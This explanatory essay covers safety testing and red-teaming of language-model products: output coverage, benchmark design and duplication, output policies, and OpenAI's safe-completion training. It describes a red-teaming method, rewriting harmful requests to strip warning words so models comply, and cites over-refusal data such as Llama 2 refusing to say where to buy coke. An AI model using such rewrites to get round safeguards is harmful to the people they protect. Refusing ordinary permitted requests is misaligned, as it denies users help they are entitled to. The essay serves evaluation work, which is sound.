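# Output-side coverage in safety evaluation and red-teaming of language-model products

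## Requests, responses and what a safety test covers

A safety evaluation of a language-model product tests whether, and how often, the product gives people harmful responses. The company that built the product may run one before release, and an outside auditor or a hospital deciding whether to buy the product may also run one. A common method is to write a list of requests that sound dangerous, send each one to the product and count the refusals. This is a useful measure of how the product handles the kinds of misuse the testers thought of, but it doesn't measure how the product responds to other requests, including innocent ones.

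A *request*, or prompt, is whatever a user or a program sends to the model, including earlier turns of the conversation. The *response*, or output, is what comes back to the user. The *product* is a language model together with its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and any filters, memory, tools and interface the company has added. Risk depends on the product as well as the model. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, who test products at Microsoft, point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the same model could help with creative writing or summarise patient records, and that the medical use carries much more risk.

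### How a request becomes a response

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Software called the decoder then picks a token, which is added to the text, and the step repeats.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example: a customer-support agent with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

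p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses.

| Next token | Score | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

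The scores are the same at every temperature, but the chance of a denial goes from about 1 in 1,000 to about 8 in 100. This matters for safety testing because the token in the last row could instead be the opening word of a harmful answer, and a response that almost never appears at one setting can appear regularly at another. Each token also affects the choice of the next, so one unlikely pick early on can change the rest of the response. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the least likely tokens before the draw.

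Even at a temperature of zero, where the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different responses. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers. The last digits of the scores therefore shift with the load on the server, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in both live services and offline runs.

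The user's message is only part of the model's input, which also includes the system prompt, earlier turns, stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results. If any of these changes, the same message becomes part of a different request. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a seed cannot keep a web page from changing.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts produced responses that received more than one of the verdicts "refuse", "partial" and "comply". Some of this variation came from inconsistent judging rather than from the model, and the models were small (7 to 12 billion parameters), so the figure may not apply to large commercial systems. Still, a tester who sends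 each request once sees only one of the responses the model could give.

### What testers count

A *test suite* is a fixed set of requests with a rule for scoring the responses. The *judge* is the person or program that applies the rule. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual kinds of judge: keyword lookups, trained text classifiers, a second language model, and people. The main result is normally the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce a response the judge counts as harmful. If 12 out of 200 attempts do, the rate is 6%.

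The formula is trivial, but the rate it gives depends on how success is judged. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), found that some researchers decide success by looking for stock phrases such as "I am sorry", while others ask a language model for a verdict. Rates based on such different methods are hardly comparable, even for the same product and requests.

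*Red-teaming* is a search, by people or by models, for requests that make a product behave harmfully. *Input-side testing* starts from a list of requests that the testers consider harmful and checks how the product handles them. *Output-side testing* starts from a definition of the responses that must not occur and looks for any request that produces them. *Output coverage* is the share of a product's possible harmful responses that testers have looked for. An attack success rate of zero does not indicate how high output coverage is, because testers can get that result with a very short list of requests.

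### Four combinations of request and response

Requests can be openly harmful, meaning that the harm is there on the face of them, or ordinary-looking. Responses can be safe or harmful. That makes four combinations, here with invented examples about drinking and driving:

| | Safe response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| **Openly harmful request** | A user asks for reassurance about driving home after six beers. The response is no, with advice to call a taxi. | A user asks for the same reassurance and gets it. |
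| **Ordinary-looking request** | A user asks how to unwind after work. The response suggests a walk or a film. | A user asks how to unwind after work. The response suggests a few drinks at a bar before the drive home. |

A suite of only openly harmful requests does not cover the lower half of this table, so it cannot find the harmful answer about unwinding after work, no matter how many requests it contains or how good its judge is.

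The subject of the examples comes from a test in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) for models disposed to encourage drunk driving. Of its 80 prompts, 48 are on everyday matters: making the commute more pleasant, relaxing at the end of the working day, and planning an evening out. None of these mentions drinking and driving, so a model fails on them only if it brings up the idea unasked. An earlier version used openly harmful prompts that asked for permission to drive after drinking. The researchers dropped that design because it rewarded any model that reassures users about everything.

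*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, provides real counts. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts covering sexual content, self-harm, hate and violence. The team sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with no system prompt and the content filters off. Annotators then labelled the prompts and responses separately.

| | Safe response | Harmful response | Total |
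|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt labelled harmful** | 745 | 109 | 854 |
| **Prompt labelled safe** | 364 | 32 | 396 |

Testers with only the 854 harmful prompts would have found 109 of the 141 harmful responses and missed the other 32, or 23%. Annotators rated 29 of the missed responses at the lowest severity level, 3 at the middle level and none at the top. One of the three middle-level responses described how the thumbscrew crushed fingers, after a prompt that simply stated that the device was an early modern instrument of torture. Many readers would consider that response historical information rather than harmful content. The 23% does not predict the miss rate for real users, because the annotators wrote the prompts to cover categories and severity levels instead of drawing them from user traffic.

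The number of harmful responses a product gives in real traffic depends on the mix of requests as well as the failure rate for each kind. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1 request in 100 is openly harmful, and that a product fails on 10% of those and on 0.1% of everything else. Out of 100,000 requests, the 1,000 openly harmful ones yield 100 harmful responses and the 99,000 ordinary ones yield 99. Ordinary requests therefore produce about half the harmful responses, even though the product's failure rate on them is a hundred times lower. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the same harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who did nothing to provoke it than when an attacker extracts it.

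"Ordinary-looking" needs some care, since a harmless request can contain an alarming word. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, built a suite around this problem, with 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Asked where to buy a can of coke, Meta's Llama 2 declined to help anyone obtain illegal substances. With its original system prompt the model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) later extended the approach to 580 prompts and added multi-turn conversations. In the tables above, a pointless refusal like the one about coke counts as a safe response, so they say nothing about whether a product is any use. (Developers have since turned to safe-completion training, which teaches a model to give what help it safely can instead of refusing outright.)

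Suites of this kind do include ordinary requests, but on the safe prompts the judge checks for refusals, not harm. Hu and colleagues instead gave six models all 450 XSTest prompts and 150 from another public suite, and had a GPT-5 grader rate both the prompts and the responses for harm. Depending on the model, between 6.3% and 14.0% of the prompts rated safe drew a response rated harmful. Some of those responses were again faithful history or education, so the true figure is lower, but the prompts had been public since 2023.

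### Three meanings of "coverage"

When testers say that a suite has good coverage, they may mean that it includes many kinds of harm, uses many forms of request, or samples much of the range of responses that a single request can produce. A suite can do well on any one of these and poorly on the others.

When people talk about what a safety test covers, they usually mean kinds of harm, which are also the easiest to report. Lin and colleagues describe published schemes that range from five broad harm areas to 61 specific harm types, and a tester can check off each one.

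The form of a request includes its wording, language, length and tone, and whether it arrives in one message or several. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful queries from an existing benchmark and had a model reword each one 25 times, without trickery, much as different users might phrase the same question. The rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. The results of a test suite with one phrasing per harm therefore depend about as much on the phrasing as on the harm.

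Testers most easily forget the range of responses to a single request, because one response can look like a complete result. If a product gives a harmful response to some request 1% of the time, a tester who sends the request once has a 99% chance of missing it. People who work with prompts professionally know this, and one participant in the interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand, hundreds of times, in search of rare behaviour. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) uses the term "output-space search" for the systematic version, which holds one dangerous prompt fixed and draws many varied responses to it. The term is easily confused with output-side testing, which is broader because it doesn't fix the request.

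Suites tend to be thin because the number of responses to judge grows quickly. A suite that sends one request for each of 61 harm types, once, produces 61 responses and can be described as covering every category in the scheme. With 25 phrasings of each request and 20 responses to each phrasing, the total rises to 30,500, and all of the requests might still be openly harmful.

### A short history, 2022 to 2025

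According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, the US military was using the term "red team" by the 1960s for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the term, and two papers from 2022 show how language-model researchers began to use it.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, then used a classifier to find offensive replies. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. By the team's measurement, only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive. If that share holds for the whole set, then even if every offensive question drew an offensive reply, roughly 7,000 of the offensive replies must have followed inoffensive questions. When the team trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies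 more often, it converged on asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. This was in effect output-side testing, because the team defined only the bad reply in advance.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly in open-ended conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful, partly because the models' outputs are random and two responses give twice the chance of catching a harmful one. The team acknowledged gaps in the data. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks, and some of them reused a template to get through more tasks. Nobody tried to get harmful code, although the training data included Python. The researchers also found in their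 own informal testing that role-play attacks could succeed, but the released data contained none.

Both projects had to decide what counted as a failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) made that decision a separate stage. Its method is to examine the model's outputs, define failure based on them, and only then search for prompts that cause it. The paper compares real red-teaming to "searching for a vaguely described needle in a haystack full of different needles".

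Researchers then began publishing fixed benchmarks, which are test suites that everyone can run. The best known are AdvBench, from 2023, and HarmBench, from 2024, and Larsen's 876 prompts come from these two. Both consist mainly of requests that state a harmful aim. Research was growing very fast by then. Lin and colleagues counted 2 red-teaming papers in January 2023 and 57 in February 2024. A shared list was the obvious way to compare results, but it also moved much of the field's attention back to openly harmful requests, even though Perez and colleagues had already shown how much harmful output an innocent question could draw out.

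Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had examined more than 100 products, distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming only as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which is too broad to separate the two. Benchmarking uses the same requests for every model, so it can rank models or show whether an update made things worse, but it measures only kinds of harm that somebody has already described. Red-teaming can find new kinds, but takes far more human effort. The team advises starting from the damage a product could do in its actual setting and working backwards to how it might happen, and its testers play innocent users as well as attackers.

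Open-ended searches tend to narrow, though. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises and found that testers short of time kept returning to whichever risk area produced harmful outputs most easily, so harder areas may have gone completely untested.

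## How test suites inherit their designers' idea of misuse

Designers have to decide what misuse looks like before they can write a fixed test suite. That decision shapes the first prompts, which other teams then copy into new suites. Developers also train models to refuse requests that resemble these prompts. A model can therefore score well mainly because it has learned to recognise the wording of test prompts.

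### From company rules to test prompts

Designers often take their list of harms from the rules that AI companies set for customers. For *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several members of the team then wrote requests that they judged would break laws or widely held norms. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) describes a suite of 330 prompts, 30 for each of 11 categories from Meta's and OpenAI's policies. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five popular suites, all of which take their harm categories from such policies.

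Usage policies are a sensible place to start because they are public and reflect what companies worry about. But they are rules for users, so a list of forbidden uses is unlikely to lead a designer to the drink-driving case, in which the user asked how to unwind after work and broke no rule.

Writing the prompts usually narrows the suite further. For AdvBench, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, wrote 50 harmful behaviours and used an uncensored language model to expand the set, which now holds 520. Another suite, HarmEval, includes only prompts that scored high on a toxicity classifier. According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, this selected for toxic wording rather than for requests with a clear right answer. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) excludes dual-use requests, whose answers could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose,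 to reduce ambiguity.

Designers have a good practical reason for choosing plainly harmful requests. Almost any helpful answer to such a request is a failure, so the answers are easy to judge. The drawback is that the designers exclude ordinary-looking requests from the start.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 170 test only risks their designers had already defined, mostly with predetermined triggers. Another 33 are designed to find new instances of known risks, and 2 are designed to find entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 of the 210 document their blind spots.

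### How the prompts spread

Reusing old prompts saves work and makes results comparable, and it has become more common. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues found in *SafetyPrompts* that 10 of the 43 open safety datasets from 2023 reused existing data. Of the 59 from 2024, 34 did, 10 of them entirely. For example, 25 of the 313 prompts in the popular suite StrongREJECT come directly from AdvBench. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the style of HarmBench's 200 "standard" requests on AdvBench and on the dataset of a 2023 red-teaming competition, without reusing the prompts themselves.

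Safety testing and safety training draw on the same material. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pools 69,454 harmful requests from 13 public sources, including AdvBench and HarmBench. About 70% of them come from a single dataset, WildJailbreak, whose makers also intended it for safety training. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), WildJailbreak pairs 82,728 disguised harmful prompts with refusals. It also has 78,710 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, so a model trained on it gets some practice at telling the two apart.

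This shows that training material of the right kind exists, but it doesn't show how any particular commercial model learned to refuse. A more direct approach is to reword the test prompts and see whether the refusals disappear.

### The wording of AdvBench and HarmBench

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) first examined the prompts in AdvBench and the 200 standard requests in HarmBench without using a model. They combined the two suites, removed common function words and instructions such as "write" and "create", and plotted the 40 most frequent single words, pairs and triples.

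Many of the results were what they call *triggering cues*, words or phrases that openly signal harm and so tend to prompt a refusal. Some cues, such as "steal", have a bad connotation anywhere. Others are made of harmless words, like "without getting caught", which was among the most frequent phrases. The researchers argue that even an unskilled criminal would rarely ask for help in such self-incriminating terms. Frequency plots cannot establish that, since they contain no real criminals' requests for comparison. They do show how repetitive the suites are. (Some of the marked phrases are also weak evidence of anything. Plenty of innocent people want step-by-step instructions.)

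The researchers then measured duplication. They converted every prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity of each pair within a suite. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, where 1 would mean identical vectors. More than 45% of AdvBench prompts were duplicated at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99.

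The comparison used samples of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At a threshold of 0.85, about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the maths problems. HarmBench did much better, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% in the matching maths sample. The measure may slightly overstate duplication in AdvBench, because many of its prompts are short commands with the same opening words, but this is less of a concern at 0.95 than at 0.85.

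For their tests on models, Golchin and Wetter treated prompts with a similarity above 0.9 as duplicates and kept one from each group. That left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and all 200 from HarmBench. Duplicates can distort a score. Suppose a model fails on 10 of the 207 distinct requests, none of which has a duplicate. Its failure rate is 4.8% on the distinct requests but only 1.9% on the full suite, because the full suite counts refusals of duplicated requests more than once.

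### Removing the cues

Next, Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite each request to remove the triggering cues while keeping its harmful aim and details. They sent the originals and the rewrites to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. They later repeated the test on StrongREJECT, leaving out the 25 prompts from AdvBench and replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.

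| Suite | Requests tested | Mean attack success, original wording | Mean attack success, cues removed | Range across models, cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 79.7% to 95.7% |
| HarmBench (standard) | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 70.5% to 89.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 74.0% to 96.5% |

Every model failed far more often on the rewritten requests. GPT-4o failed on none of the original AdvBench requests and on 81% of the rewrites. Grok 4 had the highest failure rate on the original HarmBench wording, 36%, which rose to 80% on the rewrites. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 revise the unsuccessful requests for up to four more rounds, attack success rates reached 90% to 100%. These figures measure what a persistent attacker can do, so the first-round figures in the table are better evidence about the cues.

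All ten models predate the current generation, and the researchers shared their findings with the developers, so the same rewrites might be less effective today. The result still matters when reading old scores, because those models had looked safe on the same suites.

### Did the rewrites keep the intent?

If a rewrite had made a harmful request harmless, a helpful answer to it would not be a failure. The study partly guarded against this by giving the judge a written description of the original harmful aim and requiring it to rate a response as safer if it no longer served that aim. Answers to the rewritten requests also had to be usable in the real world to count as successes, while answers to the original requests did not. Both rules should have lowered the scores for the rewritten requests.

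However, this protection depends on the judge, and the human check in the study covered responses, not rewrites. The rewriting also changed both the framing and the vocabulary of requests, and no test condition changed the framing while leaving the cues in. The study therefore shows that the models' refusals depended heavily on how a request was put, but not how much of the effect came from the cue words alone.

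An output policy (the written statement of which responses are not allowed) can forbid detailed, usable help with a serious crime, whatever the request looked like. For a tester who starts from harmful responses, this weakens the objection that a model isn't clearly wrong to answer when a harmful aim is only implied, since an innocent person might have sent the same request.

### Was the judge sound?

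GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the answers, which is not ideal. To check its judgments, three human experts rated 100 randomly chosen responses. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority verdict 90% of the time on safety and 94% on practicality. The experts agreed with one another less often, on average 82% of the time on safety and 77% on practicality.

Those figures make the judge look somewhat better than it is because, as Golchin and Wetter acknowledge, most of the ratings fell into one class. If the experts had called 85 of the 100 responses unsafe, for instance, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with them 85% of the time. Judges can also differ widely from one another. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored one set of responses with five suites' judging methods and got unsafe rates from about 12% to 97%.

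Even so, judging errors of the size found in the human check are too small to explain the result. If the judge was wrong about 10% of all responses, always by calling a safe response unsafe, the AdvBench figure would fall from about 88% to about 78%, which is still about twenty times the 3.86% for the original wording. A much stricter definition of harm could lower it further, but would probably lower the 3.86% too.

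### Do real misusers avoid overt wording?

Golchin and Wetter say that test suites inherit their designers' idea of misuse, and cite earlier work on computer security and social engineering. They did not measure this, and the evidence from actual use is mixed.

Some users do try to disguise what they are doing. Researchers have collected jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, from public forums, and the WildJailbreak dataset was built using tactics from real users. But many of these jailbreaks are templates, which *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* describes as leaving the harmful request unchanged and adding text around it. A person who uses one may still state their aim openly inside the template.

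Other users don't seem to bother with disguise. Yu and colleagues give rates of sensitive requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations: about 59 in 1,000 involve sexual content, 8 in 1,000 violence or extremism, and 1 in 2,000 self-harm. Requests that somebody could recognise as sensitive are therefore common in real traffic, but a count like this would miss the best-disguised ones, so it can't give the proportion of misusers who hide their aims.

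*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from another chatbot log. The suites' prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison confirms that the suites don't represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. It doesn't show whether the suites resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could answer that question.

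Fortunately, a tester doesn't need a precise answer. Suppose a share d of harmful requests is disguised as well as the rewrites were, and the rest are as blunt as AdvBench. With the average figures for the ten models, the overall failure rate is

(1 − d) × 3.86% + d × 87.54%

If d is 5%, the rate is about 8%, double the score on the original suite. If d is 10%, it is about 12%. Most real users are probably worse at disguise than GPT-5.1 with worked examples, which would lower these rates. But the AdvBench score estimates the failure rate well only if almost all misusers are blunt, which nobody has shown.

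The study's rewritten prompts, like the originals, were all written as if by someone who wanted to do harm. A suite of cleverly disguised requests would better test how a product handles malicious users, but it would still leave out innocent ones.

### Who writes the prompts

This pattern seems to hold across the whole field, not just in these two suites. The SafetyPrompts review covers 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Röttger and colleagues began with 44 they knew of, added 51 that other researchers suggested through a public website, and found the remaining 49 by following references.

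About half of the datasets, 70, are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them. Another 26 consist of templates with slots for different words. Fully synthetic datasets are a growing minority. Language models, usually some version of GPT-3.5, wrote all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. Very few datasets contain natural conversations between users and models. Röttger and colleagues warn that the growing attention to jailbreaks may suit the threat from sophisticated attackers but misses the risks to vulnerable people with no malicious intent.

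Of the 144 datasets, 113 are also only in English, and 10 are only in Chinese. The review stops at the end of 2024, but a later catalogue, *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), still finds that English-only benchmarks dominate. Outsiders can't assume that companies fill these gaps privately. Röttger and colleagues looked at the release documents for 29 leading models and found safety results for 16. For 11 of those, the developers had used undisclosed data, so outsiders can't check who or what the prompts represent.

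For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners in eight countries about how they make and use such datasets. Twelve had created their own datasets and ten had reused existing ones, often keeping the definitions of harm built into them.

Nineteen of the 22 participants worked only on single-turn exchanges, with one request and one response. Many built their tests without a particular product or setting in mind. They often didn't address who was at risk, because they tended to picture a generic population and did not consider groups such as teenagers or older adults separately. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

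The individual accounts show how personal judgements enter a dataset. One participant focused on illegal activities because these seemed the most important and "most straightforward" cases. Another, whose team was building a test about social stigmas, asked people for examples and kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the US. A third could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked.

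The sample is small, and 15 of the 22 interviewees were PhD students. The interviewers invited 16 people from industry and only three accepted, so the findings may not describe red teams inside large companies. The findings are more informative about public suites, because the interviewers recruited from the people behind the most downloaded and cited datasets and papers.

### Auditing a suite

A reader can find most of these assumptions in an afternoon by drawing 50 prompts at random and having two people independently answer four questions about each one. A random sample is better than the examples in a paper or on a website, which may be unusually varied. The last column gives the typical answers for AdvBench.

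| Question | What to record for each prompt | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the designers imagine asking? | Any sign of age, job, health or relationship to the product | Nobody in particular |
| In what words and language? | The language, and whether the prompt contains a triggering cue | English, with frequent cues |
| In how many turns? | The number of earlier messages | One message, with no history |
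| With what motive? | Whether an innocent person could plausibly have sent it | To do something harmful |

The readers will sometimes disagree, most often about motive. The prompts they disagree about are worth listing separately, because they are likely to be the kind of dual-use request that designers tend to remove. If none of the 50 prompts could have come from an innocent person, prompts with a possible innocent sender probably make up less than 6% of the suite.

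To check where the prompts came from, evaluators can also remove near-duplicates, report how many distinct requests remain, and search for those requests in older public suites. If two suites share a source, good scores on both are partly the same evidence. HarmBench's standard requests would raise this concern even if none had been copied word for word, because their writers modeled them on AdvBench.

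The auditor can then compare the answers with the people who will use the product. Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant for patients, and the supplier offers a good AdvBench score. Its users will include worried relatives and people in pain. Some will write in Spanish, many will ask the important question only after several messages, and few will want to cause harm. The score covers almost none of this, so the hospital needs tests designed for those users.

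Translating the existing prompts would fill only part of the gap, because the same prompt can produce different failures in different languages. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect their eyesight. In English, the model said that long use would inevitably ruin their vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would save trouble later. In Chinese, it told them not to worry and to use the phone as much as they liked.

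## Defining harmful responses before choosing prompts

A hospital that needs safety tests suited to its own patients should write its output policy before writing any test prompts. The policy defines which responses are forbidden and how severe each violation is, so that every judge applies the same rules to whatever the testers find.

### The parts of an output policy

Most evaluators can adapt a public list of harms. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons with rules for 12 categories of harmful response. Some categories cover physical harms, such as violent crime and self-harm, and others cover non-physical harms, such as defamation. Two of the 12, sexual content and specialised advice, depend on the setting, so a tester can leave them out where such responses do no harm.

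Each category needs a threshold, because a ban on "violent crime" alone would also prohibit news reports about it. For most crimes, the MLCommons rules allow a response to describe the crime but not to "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. The answer that suggested a few drinks before the drive home fails this test, even though it doesn't explain how to commit a crime. The threshold is stricter for child sexual exploitation, where a description alone is a violation. A statement counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

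Information that could help with a crime is harder to classify. Under the same rules, a product may repeat general facts that anybody could find with a search engine, unless the user shows malicious intent. It may not reveal obscure knowledge or turn public facts into a plan of action. The restriction on plans is important for language models because people often use them to organise scattered facts.

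A public standard may still be wrong for a particular product. For medical advice, MLCommons judges check for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is accurate. A hospital could not use that rule, because a dangerous dose would pass as long as the response also recommended seeing a doctor. Its own rules for medicines might look like this invented example:

| Part of the policy | Draft rule for advice about medicines |
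|---|---|
| Not allowed | A dose, combination or change of medicine that could injure the patient, or reassurance about a symptom that needs urgent care |
| Allowed | Facts from the patient leaflet, and help with contacting a pharmacist or doctor |
| High severity | Death or lasting injury is a realistic result |
| Medium severity | The patient would probably need treatment |
| Low severity | The response omits a caution, but injury is unlikely |
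| What the judge sees | The whole conversation, and any patient details the product had |
| Unclear cases | A pharmacist decides, and the evaluators count these cases separately |

How much of the conversation a judge sees can reverse its verdict. If the user said three messages earlier that the patient is a small child, an answer giving the normal adult dose is harmful, but a judge shown only the last exchange would pass it.

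The policy should also state in which settings it allows content that would otherwise be a violation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behaviour, prohibits sexual content involving minors in every setting. It restricts detailed instructions for dangerous or illicit activities, with no exception for history or education, though a model may translate or summarise text that the user supplies. It allows sensitive content, such as gore, in historical, medical or artistic settings, so the thumbscrew answer in the Microsoft data would probably be acceptable.

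OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) advises customers on writing the policy that the model uses to classify text. It recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria and a few short examples of text that breaks the policy and text that doesn't. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", and stating which category takes precedence when two apply. In early tests the model worked best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, or about a page, so evaluators with a long policy may do better to give an automated judge one category at a time.

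A good policy on harmful responses does not automatically widen the range of prompts tested. The AILUMINATE prompts represent two kinds of imagined user, and Ghosh and colleagues describe both as "malicious or vulnerable". A tester who borrows the benchmark's rules for judging responses may still need prompts that represent other users.

### From the user's intent to the effect of the response

OpenAI made a similar shift from requests to responses in how it trains models. Under its earlier policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused if the prompt asked for something close to "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, and otherwise answered in full. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this policy with two prompts that ask for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered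 the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one.

The researchers call the blunter prompt malicious, but it states no harmful aim either, so the pair mainly shows how much the wording mattered. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, notes that such a question could come from a student, someone preparing a fireworks display or someone building explosives. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in the new way, withheld the figures when given the engineering-style prompt. It referred the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

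The test under the new policy is whether a response gives "meaningful facilitation", meaning that it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, ideas and the disclosure of sensitive data can all do this. For example, if a user asks how car thieves work, a model may give a broad overview of well-known methods but may not give help that someone could act on.

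The change gives legitimate users less help. A licensed pyrotechnician who sent the engineering-style prompt would have got the figures from o3 but would now have to look them up. OpenAI accepts this drawback because the model cannot distinguish the pyrotechnician from someone who intends harm.

### Training for bounded answers

To teach the policy, OpenAI gave a model safety-related prompts with the relevant rules and recorded its reasoning and answers. A judge model removed the unsafe answers. OpenAI then trained on the remaining examples with the rules removed from the prompts, so that the model would learn to apply the rules without seeing them.

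In these examples, the model responds in one of three ways. It answers directly when a request is harmless. When the policy restricts the content but doesn't prohibit it, the model gives a *safe completion*, which is high-level guidance without operational detail. When it cannot safely help even in part, it refuses, gives a short reason and suggests an alternative.

A second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and training favours the ones with higher rewards. One reward model scores each response for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

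r = h × s

Helpfulness can be direct, through doing the task, or indirect, through a clear explanation or a useful alternative. With invented scores for four responses to one dual-use request, the formula gives:

| Response | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (h × s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful answer | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Bounded answer | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
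| Bounded answer with slightly too much detail | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the two scores prevents a very helpful answer from making up for a severe violation. If OpenAI had averaged them instead, the full harmful answer would have scored 0.48, close to the bare refusal's 0.55.

The formula can reward trading safety for helpfulness when a violation is mild. In the last row, the extra detail raises h from 0.60 to 0.80, so the overly detailed answer would outscore the bounded one if s stayed above 0.75. With s at 0.80, for example, it would score 0.64. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how steeply the safety score falls just past the threshold. Testers can avoid this trade-off by counting each response as either safe or unsafe and reporting severity separately.

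### What the evaluation found

Yuan and colleagues tested the approach on about 9,000 anonymised, safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. About two-thirds concerned illicit activity. Each model answered every prompt four times, giving roughly 36,000 responses per model. An automated grader marked each response safe or unsafe under the policy for its category, and another rated helpfulness from 1 to 4. A classifier labelled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious, using only the conversation before the response.

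The first comparison was controlled and used two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The second compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, training data and general ability.

| Comparison | Safety with safe-completion training | Helpfulness of the safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Better on dual-use prompts, similar on benign and malicious ones | Slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts, over 1 point higher on malicious ones |
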